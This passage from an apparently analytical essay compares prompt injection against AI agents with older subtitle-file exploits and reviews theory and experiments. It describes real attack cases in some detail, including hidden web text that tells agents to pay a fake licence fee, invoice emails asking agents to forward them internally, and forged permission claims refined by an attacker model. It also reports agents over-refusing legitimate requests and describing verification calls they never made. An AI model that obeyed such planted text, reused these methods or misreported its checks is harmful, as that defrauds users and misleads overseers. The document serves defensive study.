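*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, gives clearer evidence of criminal intent. It describes two groups of fraudulent websites. One site posed as software documentation, with text hidden from human visitors that told AI agents they had to buy a $3 licence to get rid of an error. An agent helping a programmer might therefore pay the attacker, believing this was part of its task.

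Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, removed any spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid, though no real money was involved. The test showed that the scam could work on an agent with unrestricted access to payments. Zscaler says the results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they are not evidence that the scam had worked on anyone's agent outside the test.

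The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet is the closest thing to evidence of victims. It had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the small amount the website requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. The wallet would not show every sale, because the site also accepted cards. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the page offered the same false licence to human programmers.

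The small price may have been deliberate. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that payments of $1 to $5 could avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people typically set for agents.

The other fraudulent site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it was included among other sources, and a different model accepted it when it was the only source.

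*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, presents these attempts as actual losses. Its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, states that the websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments and that users lost money. Zscaler reported neither. Mic's article on the subtitle flaws made much the same mistake.

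### Email fraud began to address AI assistants

Criminals had put instructions for AI systems in emails before these websites came to light, but mostly to get past security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, with hidden text telling an AI scanner to classify the message as harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real attacks was meant to mislead security tools. The injection only helps such an email reach its intended victim, who is still a person.

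Hidden text is a poor guide to how common these attacks are. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters that can conceal instructions from people. The first version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. The corrected search showed a sharp rise in matches on 9 February 2026. The rise came from ordinary phishing about financial matters, in which senders used the characters to evade filters, not to instruct a model.

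Other phishing emails contain hidden passages about harmless subjects, apparently to get an AI filter to classify the whole message as safe. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew about seeing a few dozen different examples in one week, but had not seen the tactic work.

By October 2026, some emails were aimed at the assistants that summarise and sort people's messages. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October. The emails contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make the recipient's assistant present the email as genuine or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that told an assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

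*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a more elaborate fraud that Sublime Security saw on 22 October. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, under the names of their companies' founders or chief executives. They contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with an invented email thread and a discount that was about to expire. They also contained a request, invisible to the recipient, for any AI agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice, to an address that appeared to belong to the target's accounts-payable department.

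The attacker only needed the agent to forward the invoice, not to pay it. An invoice forwarded from a colleague's mailbox may look more credible than one from outside, and forwarding email is a routine task that a company might let an agent do without approval. Sublime tried the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not describe any model that forwarded the message or any company that paid.

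Prompt injection does seem to have harmed some people. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a French-language post from another security company, put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful as of May. Victims are especially hard to confirm in invoice fraud, because the visible part of the email can deceive a person without an AI agent's help. A company that paid one of the October invoices would have to check what its agent did with the message before blaming the hidden text.

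## The view that both are the same mistake

Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of research on how programs handle input, treats the seemingly unrelated memory-safety bug in VLC and script injection in Popcorn Time as the same mistake. In this view, developers assume that incoming data is passive, when it directs the program that reads it. Several security researchers now explain prompt injection the same way.

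### Every input is a program

Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) write in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* that "every input is in fact a program for its target." They mean this almost literally. A program reading a file is always in some state, such as waiting for a number or collecting a line of text. Each character can move it to another state, and along the way the program copies text, reserves memory or skips ahead. By choosing the characters, the file's writer chooses which of these steps the program takes and in what order.

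They give the example of a multimedia file, which people wrongly take to be inert because it seems to be "just data about pixels or sound waves". A subtitle file seems even more harmless, since it usually holds only words and times.

An SRT parser reads a caption number, then two times, then text, and a blank line returns it to the start. If these steps are its only states, an attacker can only choose how it moves among them. But VLC's function for JACOsub files could reach states that its programmers had not planned, such as reading past the end of a caption. LangSec researchers call the accidental computer that results a "weird machine", and they regard an exploit as a program written for it.

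Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) had already applied this reasoning to injection in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. They point out that in SQL injection, the database receives a query that is valid for a database but not for the application that sent it. They attribute every kind of injection to a weak boundary between data and control. Buffer overflows blur the same boundary at a lower level, where the attacker's text affects the running machine code instead of a query or a script.

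On this account, VLC and Popcorn Time had the same problem, because a caption determined what the processor did next in VLC and what the browser engine did next in Popcorn Time. Kodi had it too, because an uploader's file name could change the address the player fetched a file from. LangSec (2026), the field's annual workshop, still states the principle just as broadly: any software that processes inputs is an interpreter, and the inputs are its programs.

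### The remedy is a simpler input language

If input is a program, checking it means predicting what it will do. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can do this for all programs. Bratus and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the input language simple enough to check completely, and reject any input outside it.

They recommend two classes of language, regular and deterministic context-free. Regular languages are simpler, and a program can check whether a file follows one using a fixed amount of memory, however long the file is. Deterministic context-free languages also allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but each valid input still has only one reading. For more complex languages, there may be no general way to tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs, so one program may approve a file that another reads differently.

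Plain SRT could come close to this standard. A developer could define a caption as a number, two timestamps in a fixed format and a few short lines without markup, and have the player reject everything else. Such a player would not have needed the JACOsub code that contained VLC's worst bug. In Popcorn Time, the same rule would have stopped scripts in captions from reaching the web page.

It would also have refused many files that people can now use. Bratus and colleagues accept that drawback and object to document viewers that "fix" faulty input instead of discarding it. W3C made the opposite choice with its forgiving rules for reading WebVTT. Those rules at least specify how to recover from a mistake, so players that follow them should all produce the same result.

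Sassaman and colleagues describe a way to accept only a safe part of an input language that is already too powerful to simplify. Dejector, a system from 2005, starts with database queries known to be safe and removes every rule from the database's grammar that those queries do not need. It rejects queries with any other structure, even if the database would have run them.

### Comparisons with prompt injection

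In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) traces the mistake back to the telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its own commands as tones on the same line as the conversation. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of attack while voices and commands shared a channel.

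*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with memory corruption. They write that the common problem is that "LLM inputs are also LLM commands." From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the developer's system prompt on OpenAI's leading models with a single stock phrase. Most of their examples involve people writing to a chatbot directly, but the reasoning extends easily to retrieved content because it enters the same context window.

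*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* draws a lesson from the long struggle over memory-safety errors, which it puts at about 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. It argues that defenders cannot win while no clear boundary separates code from data, so they should move to an environment where the attack is impossible, as programmers do when they give up C for a memory-safe language such as Rust. The paper identifies no language model that offers the same protection against prompt injection.

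In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) match the two attacks part by part. They compare a computer's memory, which holds both code and data, to the numerical form in which a model represents all its text. They compare the program counter, which tracks the processor's next instruction, to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens it has read. They also offer a proof that no defence within such a model can be perfect.

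They call this comparison explanatory and keep it out of their proof. That is sensible, because attention only loosely resembles a program counter. A processor either runs an instruction or does not, whereas attention can let many tokens influence the output at once, to different degrees, so there is no single moment when data becomes code.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the defences instead. An operating system can mark an area of memory as data only, so the processor will not run any code an attacker has written there. The paper presents defences against prompt injection as attempts to do the same for models, but adds that they are not yet a robust boundary.

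*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, gives a longer list of precedents, including phone tones, buffer overflows, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and Office macros. It concludes that the industry is "making the same mistakes again", but also that these mistakes are now "inherent to the LLM technology", which makes them harder to deal with. CERT.at had not seen any LLM equivalent of the prepared statements that protect databases. The article therefore supports the view that both attacks stem from the same mistake, but offers little hope that the same kind of fix will work for both.

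It also separates programming errors from bad design decisions, and puts macros in the second group. Microsoft allowed Office documents, which users mainly saw as passive, to carry code. The code ran as intended, so careful programming could not have prevented the harm. Microsoft eventually barred macros from ordinary .docx files and disabled them by default. Prompt injection resembles macros more than VLC's bugs, because a model that follows instructions in its context window is doing what its developers trained it to do.

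CERT.at's closest parallel is a misunderstanding between two people, with no software fault involved. A chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary took the request to mean that they should follow the email's instructions.

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make the comparison more systematically in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They took ten language-model risks from a list by OWASP, an organisation that catalogues common security problems, and looked for the closest older web flaw to each. They compared how the attacker's input enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses and what happens as a result. Prompt injection matched cross-site scripting, SQL injection and two related flaws in which an attacker's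 input becomes program code or a system command.

Singh and colleagues say that the older and newer attacks share underlying mechanisms. But they also say that cross-site scripting exploits syntax, while prompt injection works through meaning and context. This is a difference in how the system processes the input, which is one of their four criteria. Since they looked for the closest match to each risk, their method would have paired prompt injection with some older flaw even if the resemblance were distant.

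CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, now has an entry for prompt injection. Its title begins with "Improper Neutralization", like those of the entries for cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The wording suggests that a developer could have neutralised the text properly. For a web page, this means replacing the few characters that a browser would treat as markup, but nobody has a list of the words that a language model might treat as an instruction.

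### A language model needs free text

LangSec's remedy requires a simple input language, but people use language models because the models accept ordinary prose. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) traces both the usefulness and the weakness of these models to their ability to understand and follow instructions in natural language. Restricting an email assistant to messages in a fixed format would make it safer, but it would then be unable to read most email.

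Checking the form of the text would not help much either. A parser can reject a malformed file, but a language model will continue almost any sequence of tokens that fits in its context window, so even a perfect check for valid input would let nearly everything through, including the hostile text.

The other option is to accept only a safe part of the language, as Dejector does for databases. Dejector works because hostile queries differ in structure from safe ones. An equivalent for email would need a grammar that accepts every message people might legitimately send and rejects those that would divert an assistant. But the same request to forward an invoice could be legitimate or hostile, depending on who sent it and why, and a grammar couldn't distinguish the two.

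Software developers noticed this difficulty as soon as the attack had a name. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. He quoted a reply from a programmer known as Glyph, who said that the older fixes correct errors of syntax, whereas AI of this kind has "no formal syntax" to correct. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, gives this difference as a reason not to equate prompt injection with SQL injection.

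Schneier also notes a limit to his telephone comparison, in a passage that Willison later quoted. Phone companies could separate commands from conversations, but a language model is useful partly because the data it receives changes what it does, which Schneier calls "a feature, not a bug". He still expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate commands from data.

Sassaman and colleagues write M for the message a sender intends, E for the process that encodes it and D for the process that decodes it. Many attacks depend on D(E(M)) differing from M, which means the receiver has extracted something other than what the sender meant. They leave aside cases where different receivers decode a message correctly but respond with different actions, and this limit in the theory matters here.

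ChatGPT's response to Rehberger's transcript is close to the cases the theory leaves aside, because the model read the text correctly and its only mistake was acting on it. Stremio's false banner also falls largely outside the theory, because it consisted entirely of permitted markup and would have passed a complete check of the caption's form.

A defender of LangSec could reply that the theory never promised to make every input language safe. Sassaman and colleagues say that a system whose inputs are too complex to parse "cannot in practice be made secure", and prompt injection seems to support this. On this reading, the theory explains both why the two attacks are alike and why the old fix does not work for prompt injection, since developers cannot simplify English the way they could simplify subtitle formats.

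This is the strongest version of the argument, though it relies partly on mathematics that applies only loosely. The proofs about what no program can check concern formal languages and programs that may run forever. A language model computes a single answer in a finite number of steps from a limited amount of text, so in principle someone could test every possible input, although there are far too many to try. The more basic obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of a hostile instruction for a program to check.

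### Strict formats for a model's output

LangSec researchers can also accept free text as input and restrict what the model produces. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono called on their colleagues to work on tool use and structured output, where a model has to answer in a fixed format that another program can read. A company that hosts language models told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 33% involved tools.

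In both cases, a conventional program parses what the model wrote, so the theory applies as it does to a media player. Von Hippel and Miyazono treat prompt injection as one way to make a model produce output that attacks the next program. In one of their examples, an assistant writes database commands and a tool runs whatever it receives. They would have the tool accept only a small, safe part of the database language. Developers can also limit the model, as it writes, to tokens that keep its output within a formal grammar.

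*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies the idea to messages between agents. Its format has eight basic message types, such as telling, asking and replying. Agents can define new types while they run, but a definition cannot refer to itself, exceed fixed size limits or change the basic eight. O'Connor used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that new definitions never make the language too complex to check.

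These guarantees cover syntax, and O'Connor acknowledges that they do not extend to what a message means or what an agent's tools do with it. In one of the paper's sample messages, an agent tells another, Bob, the time of a meeting in a quoted English sentence. The parser will never mistake that sentence for a new message type, but if Bob is a language model, it still has to read the sentence and could follow an instruction in it despite the quotation marks.

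LangSec, the workshop where O'Connor presented the paper, treated the wider issue as open in May 2026, when it held a panel on the question "Can LangSec help AI?" A strict output format can protect the program that reads the output, because a command that breaks the rules never runs. It does less when the attacker wants the model to issue an ordinary command that follows the rules.

The hidden text in the invoice emails of October 2026 was meant to trigger such a command. An agent needs only a message and an address to forward an email, and both would have been in the correct format. A stricter grammar could allow forwarding only within the company, but the command might have passed that check too, because the address appeared to belong to the target's accounts-payable department.

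## The view that the comparison misleads

A developer who thinks prompt injection is a new kind of SQL injection will expect a fix like the one databases have, and may meanwhile connect a model to tools that an attacker could turn against the model's users. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, calls the comparison dangerous and has noticed many web security specialists making it. The centre does not disclose most staff surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

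OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person into giving away money, information or access. In this view, hostile text deceives a model much as a scam deceives a person.

### Older injection flaws have a cure

David C's argument is based on how each system processes its input. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, parameterised queries can keep them apart. David C says the same is true of cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. For memory, the post cites as an example Memory Tagging Extension, an Arm processor feature that labels areas of memory and enforces the labels.

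Popcorn Time had a cross-site scripting flaw and VLC had a buffer overflow, so the argument applies directly to the subtitle case. Developers could make the same hostile file harmless by having Popcorn Time clean each caption before displaying it and by adding the missing length checks to VLC.

The contrast between data and instructions fits VLC less well than Popcorn Time. In three of VLC's four numbered flaws, the player read past the end of a caption, but nothing in the caption ran as an instruction. David C's conclusion still holds for these flaws, because a programmer can state the correct behaviour exactly: the player must never read beyond the caption's memory.

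David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, mark documents as data, or scan them for attacks. In his view, all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

The NCSC had raised the possibility over two years earlier, in August 2023, when David C wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection might be an inherent problem of the technology. The post describes a hypothetical bank whose customers can ask an AI assistant about their accounts. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in its reference. When the customer asks about the month's spending, the assistant reads the reference and sends money to the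 attacker.

The point about tokens is weaker than it seems, because a system's lowest level does not determine what people can build on top of it. A computer's memory contains only bytes, and nothing in a byte marks it as data or code. Engineers added that separation later, through processors, operating systems and programming languages. David C's case is stronger as an observation that nobody has yet built such a boundary for language models, and he claims only "a good chance" that no equivalent cure will come.

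David C also accepts part of the comparison with SQL injection. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. David C warns that companies now adding AI to most of their applications could face a similar wave of attacks.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

David C proposes treating a model as a confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority has tricked into misusing its own.

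The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use there. The same directory contained the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

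The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the notes was originally correct and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one token for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging notes. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a token for it, so the attack would fail.

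Kodi was a confused deputy in 2017. The person who uploaded a subtitle archive could not write files to a viewer's disk, but Kodi could, and it wrote them wherever the paths in the archive pointed. To fix this, Kodi only had to refuse paths outside its own temporary folder.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem for agents. If R is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, the problem arises when (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is, and the agent gives the user access anyway. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with access provides them.

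In that example, the user exceeds their rights. In indirect prompt injection, the user may have every right to the emails or money concerned, but the third person who wrote the hostile text has none. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an "authority mismatch". The author of a web page may decide what it says, but that gives them no authority over the task of a user whose agent reads it.

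### Why a language model is harder to cure

Hardy could separate the compiler's two sources of authority because different parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging notes, and each part could use its own token. A language model has no such separation, because it processes the user's request and the retrieved page in the same computation. The resulting tool call carries no reliable record of which text led to it.

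*Silent Egress* (2026) attributes the classical deputy's confusion to uncertainty about whose authority it is using, and an agent's confusion to uncertainty about what its user intended. The agent cannot reliably tell the user's request to open a page from instructions on the page itself. For this reason, David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the harm a confused model can do.

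Experiments offer some evidence of how the confusion arises. Developers label the text in a context window by source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some sources more weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put the same passages of web text under five labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each label's effect on the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the labels.

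The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. For one type of passage, it gave an average probability of 85% to the correct source. Removing every label lowered this to 83%, and putting the whole conversation under a wrong label brought it back to 85%. Writing style, which an attacker can imitate, had far more influence than the label, which only the developer controls. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

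These results support David C but qualify the claim that a model makes no distinction. The models in these tests did represent who was speaking, but they inferred it from how the text sounded. Better training might lead models to give the labels more weight. That would still be a learned tendency, which is why Ye and colleagues expect developers who only train against known attacks to keep having to respond to new ones.

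### Promptware and the danger of underestimating the harm

Another objection to the database comparison is that it makes prompt injection sound too mild. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose the name "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, using an application's permissions and tools to do harm. Schneier, who had compared prompt injection to the tones of the old telephone network, is one of the paper's four authors.

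They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, script injection and attacks on an operating system's command line in ten respects, including what runs the attacker's text, how predictable the result is and how far the damage can spread. They describe the harm from SQL injection as largely confined to the database. Prompt injection can affect anything the application can reach, and researchers have used it to steal data, stream video of users and run programs.

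The contrast is overstated, because SQL injection can do much more than read or change records. David C notes that it can let an attacker run code as the database server. In both kinds of attack, the damage depends on the permissions of the compromised system.

Brodt and colleagues find that prompt injection has more in common with script injection, because both take effect inside an application, can spread widely and may end with the attacker running code. Popcorn Time fits this description, since a script in a caption could run commands on the viewer's computer. The paper therefore strengthens the comparison with Popcorn Time, although it rejects the one with databases. VLC's overflow falls outside the paper's definition, which excludes attacks that corrupt memory.

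The paper also divides attacks into seven stages borrowed from the study of malware, such as persisting in a system and spreading to others. It reviews 36 studies and incidents. The abstract reports at least 21 documented attacks that involved four or more stages, while the introduction reports at least 15 against systems in public use. The paper describes the stages as an aid to thinking and acknowledges that real attacks may skip or merge them.

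Later findings gave the malware comparison some support. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reported that OpenAI's internal testing system had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI compared them to a computer worm, as Greshake and colleagues had done with their email test in 2023, but saw no effects outside its simulations.

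Like David C, Brodt and colleagues trace prompt injection to a lack of separation between instructions and other input. Their objection to the database comparison is about how much damage prompt injection can do, while David C's is about whether it can be fixed.

### Both the players and the models did what their makers built them to do

Calling the players' flaws bugs and prompt injection a feature does not separate the two cases well, because only VLC's flaw, which broke the rules for using memory, is clearly a bug. The web engine inside Popcorn Time ran scripts in a page, as web engines are meant to do. Kodi unpacked an archive into the folders the archive specified. Hardy's compiler likewise wrote its notes to the file the customer had named.

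Popcorn Time's developers could say that the program as a whole had a bug, because they never meant captions to run code. A company whose assistant forwards a stranger's invoice could say the same, because it never meant that to happen either. Both programs failed to do what their developers wanted, even though each component worked as designed.

A better dividing line is whether developers can remove the unwanted behaviour without losing behaviour that people need. Captions don't need to run scripts, so Popcorn Time could block all scripts in them with almost no loss to viewers. An assistant, however, often has to act on what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. If the approval is real, the assistant should take it into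 account. A defence that prevents outside text from affecting the assistant's actions would block real approvals as well as false ones.

On this view, the assistant has to decide whether a statement in an email is true, and the statement may contain no instruction. A clerk who received the same email would face the same decision.

### OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams

OpenAI developed this comparison in several publications. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) concerned a web browser with a built-in agent. The company had trained a model to attack the agent, rewarding it for success. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a hostile email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

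OpenAI concluded that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped users would eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a careful colleague. Its help page, *Understanding prompt injections*, goes further and defines prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives the fullest reasoning. Early attackers could simply add instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such text, attackers began to surround their requests with false but plausible context. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email that looked like routine office correspondence and included false assurances about what the assistant was allowed to do. In tests with one user request, the email worked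 half the time.

OpenAI argues that a filter that looks for suspicious wording will usually miss an email like this, because detecting it amounts to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. The company recommends treating an agent like a customer-service worker who can give refunds. An employer expects some customers to lie to the worker and limits the refunds any one customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human worker in the agent's position would have.

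Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide the best experimental support for this account. They tested an email assistant whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise. Emails with ordinary false claims of permission made the assistant send a message in under 1% of cases. They then had a second model repeatedly revise the emails based on the assistant's behaviour. The second model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mainly by inventing evidence that the user had given permission. The assistant had flagged one of the original emails as a prompt injection, but treated the revised version as its user's own instruction.

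Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that such attacks are hard to rule out. Suppose an agent receives the same information in two situations, one honest and one fraudulent, and can't verify the claim that separates them. It must act with the same probability, p, in both. The fraud then succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first probability and raises the second by the same amount.

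The proof doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. It also isn't specific to language models. A person with the same email and no way to check it would face the same trade-off, so this part of the problem resembles a scam.

### Agents also fail in ways that people do not

In *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the German technology site *The Decoder* rejects OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. People can learn to recognise scams, but only the developer can repair a model. The Decoder writes that OpenAI, by equating the two, shifts responsibility to its users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

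The criticism of OpenAI is partly fair. The company advises users to limit what an agent can access and to check its requests carefully, but it also describes the training and safeguards it provides. The point about the flaw is harder to dismiss. A con artist normally needs a believable story, but Ye and colleagues found that once a model had mistaken an attacker's text for a trusted source, absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

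Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, compare a language model to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. If a customer ordered a burger and then asked for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker would hand over only the burger. The worker has instincts about risk, knows how customers normally behave and has learned the restaurant's procedures. If something seems wrong, the worker can stop and ask the boss. Models lack this habit, partly because developers train them to give confident and agreeable answers.

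People do not always stop either. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. But he needed a long phone call to do it, and Schneier and Raghavan consider models far easier to fool than people.

Experience can make agents more careful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited job and then a request that went beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no record of earlier work, but 7.0% after seeing a series of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the figure fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. A new employee might also need time to learn what falls outside the job.

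*SEA*, a test published in November 2026, allows a more direct comparison between scams and injections. He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated bank accounts, contacts and apps, and had another model try to defraud them in conversation. The attacker could only send messages, as a telephone scammer can only talk. In the Chinese version of the test, the scams' success rate ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across 11 models.

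The researchers then added prompt injections to the scammer's messages. The success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4. Against Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made the model more cautious. He and colleagues conclude that resisting scams and resisting injections are separate abilities, which suggests that an injection is not just another scam. But their injections came from the person talking to the agent, so the test does not show how the models would treat the same text in a retrieved document.

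Scale is another difference. A scammer who fools one employee learns little about how to fool the next, but many companies use the same model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took emails written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried them unchanged on three models from other companies, and succeeded in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases. An attacker can therefore practise privately and use the result on many targets. This strengthens Willison's objection to defences that work most of the time, which is that "99% is a failing grade" in application security. A shop can budget for a few false refund claims, but budgeting is harder when one successful message works in every branch.

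The subtitle attack on Stremio worked by deceiving the viewer with a false banner, which the player displayed correctly. A viewer who clicked it was in much the same position as an assistant that believes a forged approval. Social engineering is therefore a good comparison for this attack but a poor one for those on VLC, Kodi and Popcorn Time, which did not depend on deceiving anyone.

### Checking with someone, and answering for mistakes

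A worker who doubts a request can ask someone else. The closest equivalent for an agent is to ask for confirmation, as OpenAI's browser agent does before making purchases or sending emails. *The Decoder* reported that after the December 2025 update, the agent recognised the resignation email as an attack and asked the user what to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes "a separate check before dots act" for its always-on personal agents.

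Agents seldom check claims on their own initiative. In *SEA*, they could call a relative or look up a record to test a suspicious story, but on average they verified only about 14.5% of the claims that needed checking. Some described checks they had never made, including calls to the police. The scams succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where the researchers removed the ways to check. The scammers also knew more about their victims at that level, so the lack of checking may not explain the whole increase.

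Checking with another person helps only if that person has information the attacker does not control. At the hardest level of *SEA*, accomplices answered the agent's calls and confirmed the scammer's story, which made the agent more confident. A user who has to approve a payment may have read the same fraudulent invoice as the agent, in which case their approval adds no new evidence.

An agent could refuse anything doubtful, but it would then refuse many legitimate requests too. With added safety instructions, only 0.6% of the Chinese scams succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the model also refused 55% of legitimate requests in a separate test, a rate that would be unacceptable in an employee as well.

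AI agents have no close equivalent to an employee's accountability. The prospect of losing their job or being prosecuted for giving away money makes employees careful, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. Retraining can change an agent's behaviour for every user at once, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has already lost money.

Responsibility therefore falls on the people and companies that build, deploy or use the agent, though it is not yet legally clear how to divide it among them. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes that failing to test for prompt injection might be treated as negligence, under product liability or under laws that do not yet exist. In this respect an agent is more like a media player than a deceived employee, who might be blamed for being gullible. When VLC's subtitle code failed, its developer, VideoLAN, had to fix it.

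## Why the content was trusted, and how ranking delivered it

According to Herscovici and Gull, subtitle files had escaped suspicion because users and security software saw them as "benign text files", and because viewers and players treated the websites that hosted them as "a trusted source". A file's high rank on such a site was another reason to accept it, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this.

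People who build and use language models have much the same reasons to accept retrieved content: its type, its source and how high it ranked in a search. But these reasons fail differently for a model than they did for a media player.

### The kind of file

The belief that captions are only text was nearly true of the SRT format, which has no known function beyond display, but the danger was in the players. Stremio's developers seem not to have shared this belief, since they filtered captions before displaying them, which would have been pointless if they had thought captions harmless.

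Even plain text can be unsafe for a language model to read, because text determines the model's output. An attacker may need only an ordinary sentence in a transcript, not a hidden program. Some defences now treat text as untrusted by default. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents, does this for every source, including the free text in any tool's results.

Users are more likely to still hold the older belief. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page may think of the page as something to read, much as a viewer thinks of captions.

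### The place it came from

In 2017, OpenSubtitles had over 4 million entries and about 5 million downloads a day. Herscovici and Gull called it the largest online community for subtitles. Popcorn Time fetched its subtitle files from the site automatically. Stremio, many other players and the most common subtitle add-on for Kodi also used it.

Viewers had good reason to expect OpenSubtitles to supply captions that matched their film. But a wide range of people wrote those captions, as Check Point noted in a press release, and members of the public could upload them. A player that accepted anything from the site was in effect accepting files from strangers. An attacker could upload a malicious file without breaking into the site or intercepting anyone's connection to it.

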